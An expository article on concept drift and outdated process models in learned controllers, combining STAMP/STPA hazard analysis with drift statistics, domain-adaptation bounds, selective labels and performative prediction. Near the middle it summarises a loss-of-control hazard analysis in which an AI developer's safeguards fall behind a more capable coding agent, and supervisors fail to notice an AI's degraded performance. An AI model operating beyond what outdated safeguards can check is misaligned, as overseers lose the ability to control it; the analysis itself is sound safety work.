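# Training data as an outdated model of the world: concept drift and stale process models in learned controllers

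## Process models, learned controllers and the kinds of drift

Concept drift is a change over time in the relationship between a predictive model's inputs and the outcome it predicts. Machine-learning researchers study it because they usually fit a model once, to past data, and then use it while the world keeps changing. Safety engineers study a closely related problem in controllers, which are the programs, people or organisations that issue commands or decisions to keep a process within limits. Every controller acts on a process model, its own representation of the process it controls, and accidents often follow when the two no longer match. A learned controller, whose decisions come from a model fitted to data, takes much of its process model from its training data. It can therefore become outdated even when every part of it works as designed.

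Much of the safety account comes from Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, and her accident model STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Older models explain an accident as a chain of events that starts with a broken part or a human slip. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) argues that this approach worked well enough for simple electromechanical machines but is poorly suited to software-heavy systems, which can have accidents even when every component meets its specification. STAMP treats safety as a control problem. Engineers set constraints on a system's behaviour, for instance that cooling water must flow whenever catalyst flows into a reactor, and an accident means that the controllers responsible for a constraint did not enforce it.

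### The control loop

Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) takes four requirements for control from the cybernetician Ross Ashby: a goal, a way to affect the process, a way to observe it, and a model of it. Her simplest example is a thermostat. Its goal is the setpoint, say 20 degrees, and a sensor measures the room temperature, say 18. Its process model contains only the current temperature, the setpoint, and perhaps a rule or two about how heating changes the temperature. Because 18 is below 20, the thermostat switches on a heating element. New sensor readings update the model, and the thermostat switches the element off at 20 degrees.

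Air traffic control needs a far larger process model than a thermostat does, but on Leveson's account every process model contains the relations among the variables, the current state (the present values of those variables), and the ways the process can move from one state to another. Each of these parts can go wrong separately. If someone props a window open in January, the thermometer still reads correctly, but the rule that an hour of heating brings the room to 20 degrees no longer holds. With a thermostat this does little harm, because the next reading comes within minutes and an error only leaves the room cold.

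Where errors are more serious, STAMP sorts dangerous commands, which it calls unsafe control actions, into four types. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, applies these types to a chemical reactor in which a computer controls the catalyst and water valves. The catalyst starts a reaction that produces heat, and the water carries the heat away.

- It withholds a command that safety requires: it does not open the water valve although the catalyst valve is open.
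- It gives a command that creates the hazard: it closes the water valve while catalyst is still flowing.
- It gives a suitable command too early or too late: it opens the water valve too many seconds after the catalyst valve.
- It stops a command too soon or applies it for too long: it stops opening the water valve before the valve is fully open.

All four can come from a computer in perfect order. It is enough that its process model has a valve in the wrong position.

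### How a process model comes to disagree with the process

Some process models are wrong from the start. The software requirements for NASA's Mars Polar Lander did not mention that the sensors on its landing legs could generate noise. According to Leveson, the software's model then showed the craft on the ground while it was still descending, so the software shut down the engines. She regards this kind of incompleteness, where the model has no appropriate response for some state or disturbance, as the most common form of mismatch.

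Other models start out right and become wrong because feedback is missing or false. Before the crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, the cockpit display omitted waypoints behind the aircraft, which helped keep the crew from realising that the waypoint they were looking for was behind them. False feedback can be harder to notice than missing feedback. In several major accidents, including Three Mile Island, operators commanded a valve to move and received a signal that it had moved. Leveson explains that the designers had wired the signal to show that power had reached the valve, not that the valve had moved.

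A controller can also receive intact feedback but process it incorrectly, and so update its process model wrongly. All feedback takes time. A valve responds moments after the command, the process takes a while to react, and sensors take readings only at intervals. During each of these lags, the process model describes a state that has already passed. A careful designer accounts for the lag by making the controller act on a prediction of the present state, but that prediction depends on the model's relations being right. Leveson cites the systems theory principle that a control system performs no better than its measuring channel.

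### Asynchronous evolution and Ariane 5

A process model can also become outdated when people change another part of the system. Leveson uses the term asynchronous evolution for a change in one part of a system without matching changes in the parts that depend on it. She borrows the term from Leplat, who studied accidents in the steel industry. One of her examples is the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, on 4 June 1996, which ended in an explosion about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began.

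The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss of the rocket to the inertial reference system, the unit that measures its attitude and movement. The engineers had reused the unit and its software from Ariane 4 almost unchanged. One software routine aligned the unit before launch. On Ariane 4 this routine kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, so that after a late hold the launch team could restart the countdown without a fresh alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature.

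The routine calculated a value that depended on horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. The developers had looked for conversions that might overflow, found seven variables at risk and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, including the velocity-related one, because they reasoned that these were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. That was true on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. The value overflowed, and the unit reported an error and shut down, as its specification required. The back-up unit, which ran identical software, had shut down a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason.

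The main computer's process model then went wrong as well. The failed unit sent a diagnostic bit pattern to the main computer, which processed it as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. This is Leveson's case in which a controller receives feedback but updates its process model incorrectly.

The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's requirements, so tests of the unit did not cover it. Simulations of the whole flight used a software substitute for the unit. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board concluded that a ground test with simulated signals from the new trajectory would have exposed the fault. Nothing had broken, and having a second unit gave no protection because both contained the same outdated assumption.

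Ariane 5 is an easy case in one respect, because its engineers changed the rocket on purpose and could have checked each inherited assumption against the new trajectory. No one reviews changes in housing markets or epidemics before they happen, so there is no equivalent point at which to check a model's assumptions.

### Where the process model sits in a learned controller

A learned controller has the same parts, but they are stored in less familiar places. Training adjusts a large set of numbers, the weights, until the model's outputs closely match the recorded outcomes. The weights then contain the relations among the variables and, usually, the ways in which the state can change. These stay as they were when training ended until someone retrains the model. Live inputs supply the current state, such as this morning's blood test, the present camera image or today's asking price. Whether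 a policy that maps inputs straight to actions contains a process model at all is disputed. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, describe the result of ordinary training as a model that reflects the world "as it was when the model was formed".

This arrangement splits feedback into a fast loop and a much slower one. In the fast loop, inputs arrive continuously and update the state. The slow loop relies on outcomes, which are the only direct evidence of whether the relations still hold. Outcomes arrive after the label delay, the time between a prediction and the outcome that shows whether it was right, and they change nothing until someone uses them to refit the weights. The slow loop therefore usually depends on a team's schedule and budget.

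Leveson's causes of error apply fairly directly to learned controllers. A model is wrong from the start if its training data misrepresented the process. Feedback is missing when a lender never finds out whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid. Label delay is a time lag, often a long one. The account also covers software that only informs or advises a human decision-maker. Such software still controls the process indirectly and needs a model of it, so Leveson rejects the common argument that it is not safety-critical.

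### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

Statistics gives a more exact description of what can change. Write x for the inputs and y for the outcome. The training data come from a joint distribution P(x, y), the training distribution, which says how often each combination occurs. It factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y)

Drift is any change over time in P(x, y). The named kinds differ in which factor moves.

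- **Covariate shift:** P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same. A shop's customers grow older on average, while customers of any given age buy what they always did.
- **Label shift:** P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays the same. Influenza becomes more common, while its symptoms do not alter.
- **Concept drift:** P(y | x) changes. Parliament amends the tax law, and a return that complied last year no longer does.

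Label shift usually changes P(y | x) as well. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) gives the example of influenza. In an outbreak, the probability of flu given a cough rises, although flu produces the same coughs as before. Suppose that 80% of people with flu cough and 10% of people without it do. If 5% of patients have flu, a coughing patient has it with probability 0.30. If the share rises to 20%, that probability rises to 0.67. A classifier that learned the old probability now misses many cases, so by the definition above this label shift is also a concept drift. It is tractable, though, because only the prevalence has changed. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) shows how to adjust a classifier for a new prevalence by recalibrating its predictions and then re-estimating the class proportions,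 without relearning the symptoms.

The shortcut works only while P(x | y) stays fixed. Webb and colleagues give a counterexample. A factory makes equal numbers of products a and b, and 10% of each are defective. It then halves the defect rate of product a. The mix of products, P(x), stays the same, but the probability of a defect given product a falls from 0.10 to 0.05. Product a's share of defective items falls from a half to a third, so P(x | y) has changed too. A correction that adjusted only the overall defect rate would be wrong for both products.

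The literature uses the names for these kinds of drift inconsistently. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) applies "concept drift" to any change in P(x, y) because a growing number of publications do so, and Webb and colleagues define a concept as the joint distribution. Others call a change in P(x) "virtual" drift and a change in P(y | x) "real" drift. Webb and colleagues also report "prior probability shift" as a name for a change in P(y | x), whereas *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) uses it for a change in class proportions, which is label shift.

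The distinction matters in practice because it determines how drift can be detected. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) notes that one can detect a change in P(x) without labels by comparing new inputs with old ones. If P(y | x) changes and P(x) does not, only outcomes can reveal the change. In control terms, the sensors and the state estimate are fine, and the fault lies in the part of the process model that the fast loop does not update. Covariate shift is milder but can still do harm, because cases that were rare in the training data can become common, and errors that once mattered little begin to add up.

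Drift also differs in its timing. A sudden drift replaces one distribution with another almost at once, as in a stock-market crash. In a gradual drift, as *Active learning for data streams* (2023) defines it, the old and new distributions overlap for a time. Technicians produce such a stream when they switch between an old sensor and its replacement during testing. Many authors distinguish this from incremental drift. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) describes gradual drift as two data-generating mechanisms that coexist for a while, and incremental drift as one mechanism whose parameters change smoothly. Recurring drift brings back an earlier distribution, as the seasons do. A cycle of fixed length is predictable, so a model can learn the winter distribution if its training data covers several winters, rather than a single summer, and its inputs include the date.

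How short a change must be to count as sudden depends on the application, and Webb and colleagues set no threshold. For a controller, the natural comparison is with its label delay, the time it waits to learn outcomes. A year-long shift is slow for a program that learns its outcomes overnight, but a lender that waits eighteen months to see who defaults gets no evidence of the shift until it is over.

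### A house bought on last year's trend

Suppose that a program buys houses and resells them after four months. It learned from a period in which prices rose 1% a month. It correctly values a house at 400,000, buys it at that price, and forecasts a resale price of 400,000 × 1.01⁴, or about 416,200. But prices are now falling 0.5% a month, so the house sells for 400,000 × 0.995⁴, or about 392,100. The program forecast a profit of 16,200 and instead loses roughly 7,900, before any costs.

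The sensors worked, and the process model had the correct current state, today's price. The model was wrong about how that state changes, which training had fixed in the weights. If the hazard is a stock of houses worth less than the firm paid, the purchase is an unsafe control action of the second type, a command that creates the hazard. In statistical terms this is concept drift, because the expected resale value has changed for the same house at the same price. A monitor that tracked only the houses on offer and their current prices might detect nothing unusual in the first weeks.

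The problem is made worse by the four months between the first purchase and the first resale. At ten houses a month, the program has bought forty by then for nearly 16 million, and it stands to lose a little over 300,000 on them. Real house-buying firms have lost far more on wrong forecasts.

A designer could reduce this problem by giving the program last month's price change as an input. If the fitted relation is that the recent rate continues, then once a month of falling prices is on record, the program forecasts 392,100 and does not buy. The same turn in the market now reaches the program largely as a covariate shift, an unusual value of an input that the fitted relation can handle. The kind of drift therefore depends partly on the choice of inputs, because the program receives new input values but keeps the same weights. This fix is only partial, because the program also learned from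 past data that the recent rate continues, and that relation is wrong at every turning point, including the month in which this market turned.

### Three process models that can go stale

A deployed system involves at least two process models besides the program's. Leveson points out that a person who supervises an automated controller needs a model of the automation as well as of the process, since overseeing a machine requires some idea of what it will do. The 2011 book adds the designer's model of the plant, an idealisation that is formed before the plant exists and later shapes the operators' procedures and training. For a learned controller, the corresponding models are the learned system's model of the world, the operator's model of the learned system, and the developer's model of both.

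The house-buying firm's program assumes that prices rise 1% a month. The manager who approves its purchases may believe that it stops buying when the market cools, because it did so two versions ago. The developers may believe that monthly retraining keeps the forecasts current, without having noticed that the newest completed sale in the training data reflects a purchase made four months earlier. Any one of these beliefs can be out of date while the other two are sound. Retraining can also correct the program's model of the market while making the manager's model of the program wrong.

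Operators and developers of conventional systems have both relied on process models that became outdated. In 1998 controllers lost contact with the solar observatory SOHO, partly because nobody had told the operators about a functional change in a procedure for spinning down its gyroscopes. Their model of the automation had been correct until that change. The developers' original hazard analysis for embedded pacemakers assumed that patients would be adults lying quietly in a doctor's office while the device was being programmed. That assumption no longer held when doctors began to implant pacemakers in children, although the device was the same. Developers can also be wrong about their own work. Before the loss of a Milstar military satellite, each group involved in testing thought that another was testing the flight software with the actual data tape, but none was.

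People can revise their mental models on the job, an advantage over a controller with frozen weights. Leveson holds that operators do this through feedback and experiment, sometimes by crossing a limit and seeing what happens, and that formal procedures and training always lag behind the current system. Operators need contact with the process to keep their models up to date. Designers who automate a task often take the operator out of the loop, and the operator's model then becomes outdated much as the program's does, except that its training has no known end date.

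## Hazard analyses that treat a learned system as a controller

Engineers use STPA, the hazard analysis method built on STAMP, to look for possible accidents before they happen. An analyst first lists the losses to prevent, such as a death or a wrecked vehicle, and the hazards that could lead to them. The analyst then draws a control structure, a diagram of which controllers issue commands to which processes and what feedback they receive. Next, the analyst checks each command against the four types of unsafe control action and writes loss scenarios, which explain how these unsafe actions could occur. One standard explanation is that the controller's process model is wrong, so STPA gives analysts a direct way to look for outdated training data.

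Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with machine-learning components, most often self-driving road vehicles. Of these, 29 modelled only the system in operation. Qi and colleagues argue that this is normally enough for conventional systems, but that a learned component can fail because of its architecture, training or data collection, and that observing it in operation may not reveal which.

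### Tracing an unsafe command back to training

To close that gap, Qi and colleagues proposed DeepSTPA, which adds control loops for preparing data and for training, evaluating and deploying the model. They applied it to an automatic emergency braking system that uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. An ordinary STPA diagram of such a system contains sensors, a controller and actuators. The DeepSTPA diagram also includes the developers, who write the reward function, choose the simulated driving scenarios, configure the neural network and test the result. It divides the network into layers.

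The larger diagram contains unsafe control actions that the smaller one cannot. One is a developer's incomplete reward function, which can lead to wrong braking signals months later. Another is a gap between the network's estimate of an action's value and its true value. Qi and colleagues attribute this gap partly to the model generalising poorly beyond its training data, and they propose adding more varied training examples.

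Poor generalisation differs from drift because it can affect a model on its first day of use. But the diagram shows where drift would enter, because the simulated scenarios set the training distribution. An analyst can trace a wrong braking signal back to those scenarios and ask whether they still resemble the roads. Qi and colleagues rate DeepSTPA as more comprehensive than ordinary STPA, but slower and harder to carry out. The rating for comprehensiveness is their own, and it follows almost automatically from having more commands in the diagram to examine.

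In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) analysed a wider range of systems: a Dutch linear regression model that warns of sepsis in preterm infants, a Canadian reinforcement learning agent that doses insulin through an artificial pancreas, and text-to-image models that artists use for storyboards. For each system, they drew three control diagrams covering different parts of its development and use.

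The insulin agent is the clearest example of a learned controller, because it acts on the patient without a clinician in between. Rismani and colleagues treat the agent's "map of the environment" as its process model and its reward model as the rule it uses to choose doses. The sepsis model is a controller only if the hospital requires doctors to act on its alerts, because the model then constrains what they do. The alerts are feedback if doctors may ignore them.

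The most relevant loss scenario in Rismani and colleagues' analysis concerns the age and origin of training data. Model developers often use a dataset that another group collected and processed earlier, and the two groups exchange no feedback. Rismani and colleagues give the text-to-image models as their example. This lack of feedback would also let a dataset go out of date unnoticed, because the group that knows how and when the data was collected does not learn what the model is for, and the developers may not hear that conditions have changed.

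Rismani and colleagues also suggest that analysts keep the diagram current as a system adapts by recording changes in a model's internal representation as changes to its process model. But they acknowledge that developers do not control what a model learns and sometimes do not understand it, so an analyst may be able to record that the process model has changed but not how.

### Outdated process models in the people who supervise

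In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) define an AI controller's process model as the understanding of the controlled process that the AI gets from its initial training and any later training or fine-tuning. They then study people who supervise a system that contains an AI, rather than AI controllers.

Their loss scenario about distribution shift, a mismatch between training data and the data in use, is therefore about the human supervisor's process model. The supervisor believes that the training distribution still describes the operating environment. The environment changes, the AI generalises poorly to the new conditions, and monitoring does not detect this. The supervisor then relies on safety procedures that no longer suit the AI's behaviour.

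Barrett and colleagues work through a hypothetical case in which an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to read suspects' chat messages and flag planned bombings. The human operators are the controllers, and the monitoring system, including the agent, is the controlled process. The operators can update the agent, change which terms it flags or take it out of service. For feedback, they read samples of flagged and unflagged conversations and compare the agent's flags with threats they learn about from other sources.

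In one loss scenario, the operators' process model becomes outdated, for example because suspects adopt new coded language. The agent's performance falls, but the operators continue to supervise it as before. If the suspects have begun to use an everyday word to mean a bomb, this is concept drift, because the same message now calls for a different decision. Flagged conversations cannot reveal a missed threat, so operators need feedback from a sample of unflagged ones. This helps only if the person reading the sample understands the new code. An operator who doesn't will have to wait for information from another source. In another scenario, testing and approval can delay an update after the decision to make it, and the agent continues to miss threats in the meantime.

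Supervisors can also fall behind when the model changes but the world does not. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) analysed a chat assistant that recommends hiking trails. The assistant combines a large language model (LLM), developer instructions and a connection to a trail database. With help from another LLM, they listed 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50. One hazard was that the assistant might recommend trails in dangerous conditions.

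The existing application had few controls, so Hong and colleagues designed new ones and analysed those. They looked closely at one control action, in which data scientists change the version of the LLM or rewrite its instructions. In one loss scenario, the data scientists trust the improvements in a new version and do not check how it works with the database. In another, they act late because they have too much data and too few tools to see what needs attention. The first is a case of Leveson's asynchronous evolution, because the data scientists' understanding of the LLM has not kept up with the change. The second applies equally to drift in the outside world.

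The analysis also exposed a weakness in their own monitoring design. They had added a dashboard, but nothing ensured that an operator would look at it regularly or keep responding after many false alarms. They concluded that the design needed automated alerts, a procedure for tracking and eliminating false alarms, and a named person to check in with the operator every month.

A company's safeguards can similarly become outdated when its models change. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) analyses a generic AI developer that uses a coding agent on its own software. One hazard it lists is that safeguards do not match the capabilities or autonomy of the deployed model. A developer could create this mismatch by replacing the model with a more capable one and leaving the safeguards unchanged.

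### Whether a learned policy has a process model

The main objection to using STPA in this way is that a learned controller may have no process model to examine. In Leveson's chemical reactor example, the computer has a variable for each valve's position, and an analyst can ask what would happen if that variable were wrong. A learned policy may go straight from a camera image to a brake command, with no identifiable part that describes the road. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, conclude that STPA as it stands is not sufficient for reinforcement learning, which they call an end-to-end process, unlike traditional control. *RL-STPA* (2026) similarly says that STPA's steps correspond clearly to engineered components, but that analysts have to reinterpret them for trained neural policies.

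A second difficulty is that examples, rather than a written procedure, specify what a learned system should do. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes these examples as a specification that is always incomplete, because nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs. For inputs that fall between the examples, safety depends on the assumption that similar inputs should get similar responses. A careful reader could have found the omission in the Mars Polar Lander's requirements, but a training set has no written requirements to check for omissions.

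STAMP requires only a functional description of a controller. The controller's decisions must depend on how the process behaves, but it need not store a description of that behaviour in a separate component. Analysts have long applied STAMP to human operators, whose mental models they cannot inspect directly. Barrett and colleagues make the same comparison, describing both people and AI systems as somewhat inscrutable black boxes. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue more generally that analysts can reason about risk at the level of the whole system, whatever its components are. They deliberately leave the AI system's architecture unspecified, although their analysis is mostly about how organisations behave.

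The emergency braking system shows how a policy can depend on the process without describing it. Its network estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in state s. In the standard theory of reinforcement learning, the values for the best possible policy satisfy

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the immediate reward, γ is a factor that gives later rewards less weight, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. The sum runs over the possible next states, and the maximum over the actions available in each. The network computes only Q and need not contain P, which describes how the car and the road behave, but its estimates are right only for the P that held during training.

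Suppose that the developers simulated only dry roads, on which the brakes slow the car at 7.5 metres per second squared, and that the agent's inputs are speed and distance. At 15 metres per second, the car needs 15² / (2 × 7.5) = 15 metres to stop, and the agent learns to brake 18 metres from an obstacle. On a wet road, the brakes slow the car at only 4.5 metres per second squared, so it needs 25 metres to stop. The agent still brakes at 18 metres, and the car hits the obstacle at about 8 metres per second. The late braking command is an unsafe control action. An analyst can reasonably attribute it to a process model in which roads are dry, even though no variable in the network represents that assumption.

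The reply therefore shows that the method still applies, but the analyst has less to work with. The engineers of Ariane 5 could have found the unprotected conversion in the code and read the reasoning behind it. An analyst of the braking network has to think of wet roads first, and then infer the dry-road assumption from the simulation settings or discover it by testing. Some assumptions are much harder to guess. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as critical evidence for a bear, which few analysts would have listed as a possible flaw in its process model.

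DeepSTPA looks inside the network, but this helps only a little. The faults it identifies there include a convolutional layer (a layer that scans an image through a small window) whose window is too large to preserve detail. Finding this design fault does not show the analyst what assumptions about roads the network encodes.

Senczyszyn and colleagues rely on testing instead. Their method, also called RL-STPA, divides a policy's job into subtasks so that analysts can draw a control structure for it. The analysts choose the subtasks by hand, and the trained policy may not be organised the same way. They then disturb the system, for instance by hiding part of its surroundings, adding noise to its sensors and actions, delaying its inputs or changing the environment. The team demonstrated the method on a drone that navigates by itself. The drone succeeded in 100% of runs under baseline conditions,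 90% with a new type of obstacle and 55% in heavy wind. After the team added wind to the training, the drone's success rate in wind rose to 95%.

The new obstacle is mainly a covariate shift, meaning that the input is unfamiliar. Heavy wind is closer to concept drift, unless the drone also measures the wind, because the same command from the same position now moves the drone somewhere else. Performance fell much more in wind, which is consistent with this distinction, but two conditions are too few to establish a pattern. The tests also depend on the analysts' foresight, since the team could add wind to the training only because someone had thought to test it.

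### How often the loss scenarios occur

STPA identifies possible causes of accidents but does not measure how often they occur. The 1,159 hazards identified for the trail assistant are possibilities, and the intelligence agency's missed bomb threats are hypothetical. Errors in process models recur across studies partly because looking for them is part of the method, so their recurrence is weak evidence that they are common in practice. Barrett and colleagues also state that no hazard analysis technique can guarantee finding every hazard, and Rismani and colleagues add that the analysts' values and assumptions affect the result.

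The drone's measured success rates apply only to the conditions in each test. If heavy wind affects one flight in ten, a 45% failure rate in wind means 4.5 wind-related failures per hundred flights. If it affects one flight in a hundred, the same rate means 0.45 failures per hundred. To choose between these estimates, an engineer needs weather records for the places where the drone will fly, which a hazard analysis does not provide.

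## What a controller can learn about change from its own data: mathematical results

Suppose a lender uses a model to predict default from an applicant's income. In the training data, 2% of borrowers on a certain income defaulted. Rents then rise, and 6% of borrowers on that income now default. The distribution of applicants' incomes, P(x), has not changed, but the probability of default at that income, P(y | x), has tripled. This is pure concept drift, and no test on the applications alone can detect it.

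A test on unlabelled data depends only on the inputs. If the inputs have the same distribution before and after the change, so does anything the lender calculates from them, such as the average income or the model's scores. A test that raises a false alarm in 5% of ordinary months will therefore raise an alarm in 5% of months after the drift. More applications or a better test would not help detect the drift. In an evaluation of monitors for risk decisions, *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) found that pure concept drift changed none of the label-free measures in any time window, as this proof implies.

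Label-free detectors can still give useful warnings, because the two kinds of change often occur together. A recession, for example, lowers both incomes and repayment rates. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) identifies this co-occurrence as the assumption behind unsupervised drift detection. Even when the assumption holds, an alarm shows only that the inputs have changed.

The lender can detect the change fairly quickly once outcomes arrive. Suppose the lender checks 200 completed loans at this income and raises an alarm if nine or more borrowers defaulted. If defaults are independent, this rule gives a false alarm about 2% of the time when the true default rate is 2%, and it detects a rise to 6% about 85% of the time.

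Monitoring a model's errors can also miss drift. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) points out that such monitoring detects only changes that affect the model's loss, the measure of error that training minimises. Suppose a classifier predicts that every borrower in a group of equal numbers of renters and homeowners will repay. If defaults rise from 2% to 6% among renters and fall from 6% to 2% among homeowners, its overall error rate stays at 4%, but a lender that still prices loans by the old default rates charges renters too little and homeowners too much.

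### The domain adaptation bound

In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) derived an upper limit on the error of a yes/no classifier that learned from one distribution and now works on another. For a classifier h,

err_new(h) ≤ err_old(h) + d(old, new) + min{E_old |f_old − f_new|, E_new |f_old − f_new|}

The first term on the right is the classifier's error on the old data. The second is the divergence between the old and new inputs. The third is the average difference between f_old(x) and f_new(x), the expected outcomes for input x before and after the change. This average is over the old inputs or the new ones, whichever gives the smaller result.

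For the lender's borrowers, a classifier that always predicts repayment had an error of 0.02 before the change. The divergence is zero and the labelling difference is 0.04, so the bound is 0.06, which equals the classifier's error after the change.

The lender can estimate the old error from its old records. The divergence in this formula is hard to estimate from finite samples, so Ben-David and colleagues replace it with one that counts only differences relevant to the type of classifier in use. An engineer can approximate the replacement by training a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the two sets are hard to tell apart, the divergence is small.

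The labelling term contains f_new, so estimating it requires new outcomes. Ben-David and colleagues expect the term to be small in practice. This is reasonable for part-of-speech tagging, one of their examples, because a word that is a noun in a news report is usually also a noun in a medical paper. The assumption is wrong for a lender whose borrowers have just become three times as likely to default.

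A second version of the bound replaces the labelling term with λ, the lowest combined error on old and new data that any single classifier of the chosen type can achieve:

err_new(h) ≤ err_old(h) + ½ d_HΔH(old, new) + λ

Here d_HΔH is the replacement divergence, and the full theorem adds an allowance for estimating it from a finite sample. This version still requires new labels, because λ includes an error on new data. The bound can also be much higher than the true error. In the lending example, λ is 0.02 + 0.06 = 0.08, so the bound is 0.10 while the true error is 0.06, which means a high bound does not prove that a model has become worse.

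*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains why no training method can guarantee correct predictions after concept drift without new labels. Two possible futures can have the same old data and the same new inputs, but opposite correct answers for 10% of cases. A learner without new labels has to choose the same classifier for both. Whatever it predicts for those cases, its error rates in the two futures add up to at least 10%, so in at least one of them it is wrong at least 5% of the time.

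Once a few new outcomes arrive, a developer can train on the old and new data together, giving weight α to the error on the new data and 1 − α to the error on the old data. Ben-David and colleagues show that this weighted error differs from the true error on new data by at most (1 − α)(½ d_HΔH + λ). A higher α reduces the influence of the outdated records but makes the result depend more on a small and noisy sample. The best weight depends on the divergence d_HΔH and on the amounts of old and new data.

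These results assume that the samples are independent draws from two fixed distributions. A controller's records often don't meet this assumption, because its decisions affect which outcomes it records and sometimes the outcomes themselves.

### Selective labels

A lender learns outcomes only for the loans it approves, so its records have selective labels, which means that an earlier decision determined which cases have outcome data. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge releases them. Medical researchers have long studied a similar problem, called verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces it to work from 1983 on diagnostic tests, whose accuracy is hard to judge when doctors confirm the disease only in patients they select for further testing.

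The lender needs P(y | x), but its records provide P(y | x, accepted). The method in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) assumes the two are equal, which means that once x is known, the decision to accept carries no further information about the outcome. This assumption fails if loan officers base their decisions on information about the outcome that is not in x.

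Suppose half the applicants on a given income have savings, and that 2% of those with savings default, compared with 10% of those without. Loan officers ask about savings and lend only to people who have them, but nobody records the answer. A model trained on these loans predicts a 2% default rate at that income. If it then replaces the officers and approves everyone at that income, 6% of them default. The lender sees the same rise as in the first example, although no borrower's finances have changed. A drift detector tracking defaults would raise an alarm, but a team looking for the cause in the economy would not find it.

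The lender also needs some accepted cases at every income. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) warn that standard corrections for selection bias often fail even when the decision-makers had no hidden information. These corrections typically give more weight to accepted cases that resemble the refused ones. If the officers refused everyone below a certain income, there are no accepted cases below it to reweight. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) studies filling in the missing outcomes with another model's predictions, but that model also has to learn from accepted cases.

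Selective labels make drift harder to correct in one direction. The lender will eventually see more defaults if a group it accepts becomes riskier. But if a group it refuses becomes safer, perhaps because wages have risen, nothing in its records will change, and retraining will not help.

Retraining can even make the model more extreme. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example of a one-parameter model that accepts only cases that turn out well. A larger parameter always reduces the loss on those cases, so retraining raises the parameter to the highest permitted value. The outcomes of the refused cases might have limited this increase, but they are missing from the data.

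The same gap affects the evaluation of a replacement system. D’Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the available data come from the decision system that the new one is meant to improve.

### Performative prediction

Predictions can also change the outcomes that a controller does observe. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In the paper's notation, D(θ) is the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results when a decision-maker uses a model with parameters θ.

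A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss of any model on the data that its use produces. Retraining on those data therefore returns the same model. A model is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss when each is evaluated on the data that its own use produces.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. An input x is either +1 or −1, and the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θx. The true probability is ½ + μx + εθx, where μ is the input's own effect and ε is the strength of the prediction's effect. Suppose μ and ε are both 0.2. For x = +1, a model trained on data from before anyone used predictions has θ = 0.2 and predicts heads 70% of the time. Using it raises the true probability to 74%. After retraining, the model predicts 74%, and the true probability rises to 74.8%. Further rounds approach a stable model with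 θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25, where the prediction and the true probability are both 75%.

The optimal model has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.33. For x = +1 it predicts 83%, but heads comes up only 77% of the time. Its average squared error is still lower, at 0.183 compared with 0.188, because the exaggerated prediction makes heads more likely, and outcomes closer to certainty are easier to predict. "Optimal" here refers only to prediction error. A bank could similarly reduce its prediction error by charging risky borrowers so much that more of them default.

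Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model under three conditions:

- **Strong convexity:** the loss curves upwards by at least an amount γ everywhere, so each round of training has one clear best answer.
- **Joint smoothness:** the slope of the loss changes at a rate of at most β as the model or the data change.
- **Limited sensitivity:** a change of size 1 in the parameters moves the distribution by at most ε, and ε is smaller than γ/β. The measure of movement is the earth mover's distance, which counts how much probability has to move and how far.

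Each round then reduces the distance to the stable model to at most εβ/γ times its previous value. In the coin example, the distance falls from 0.05 to 0.01 and then to 0.002.

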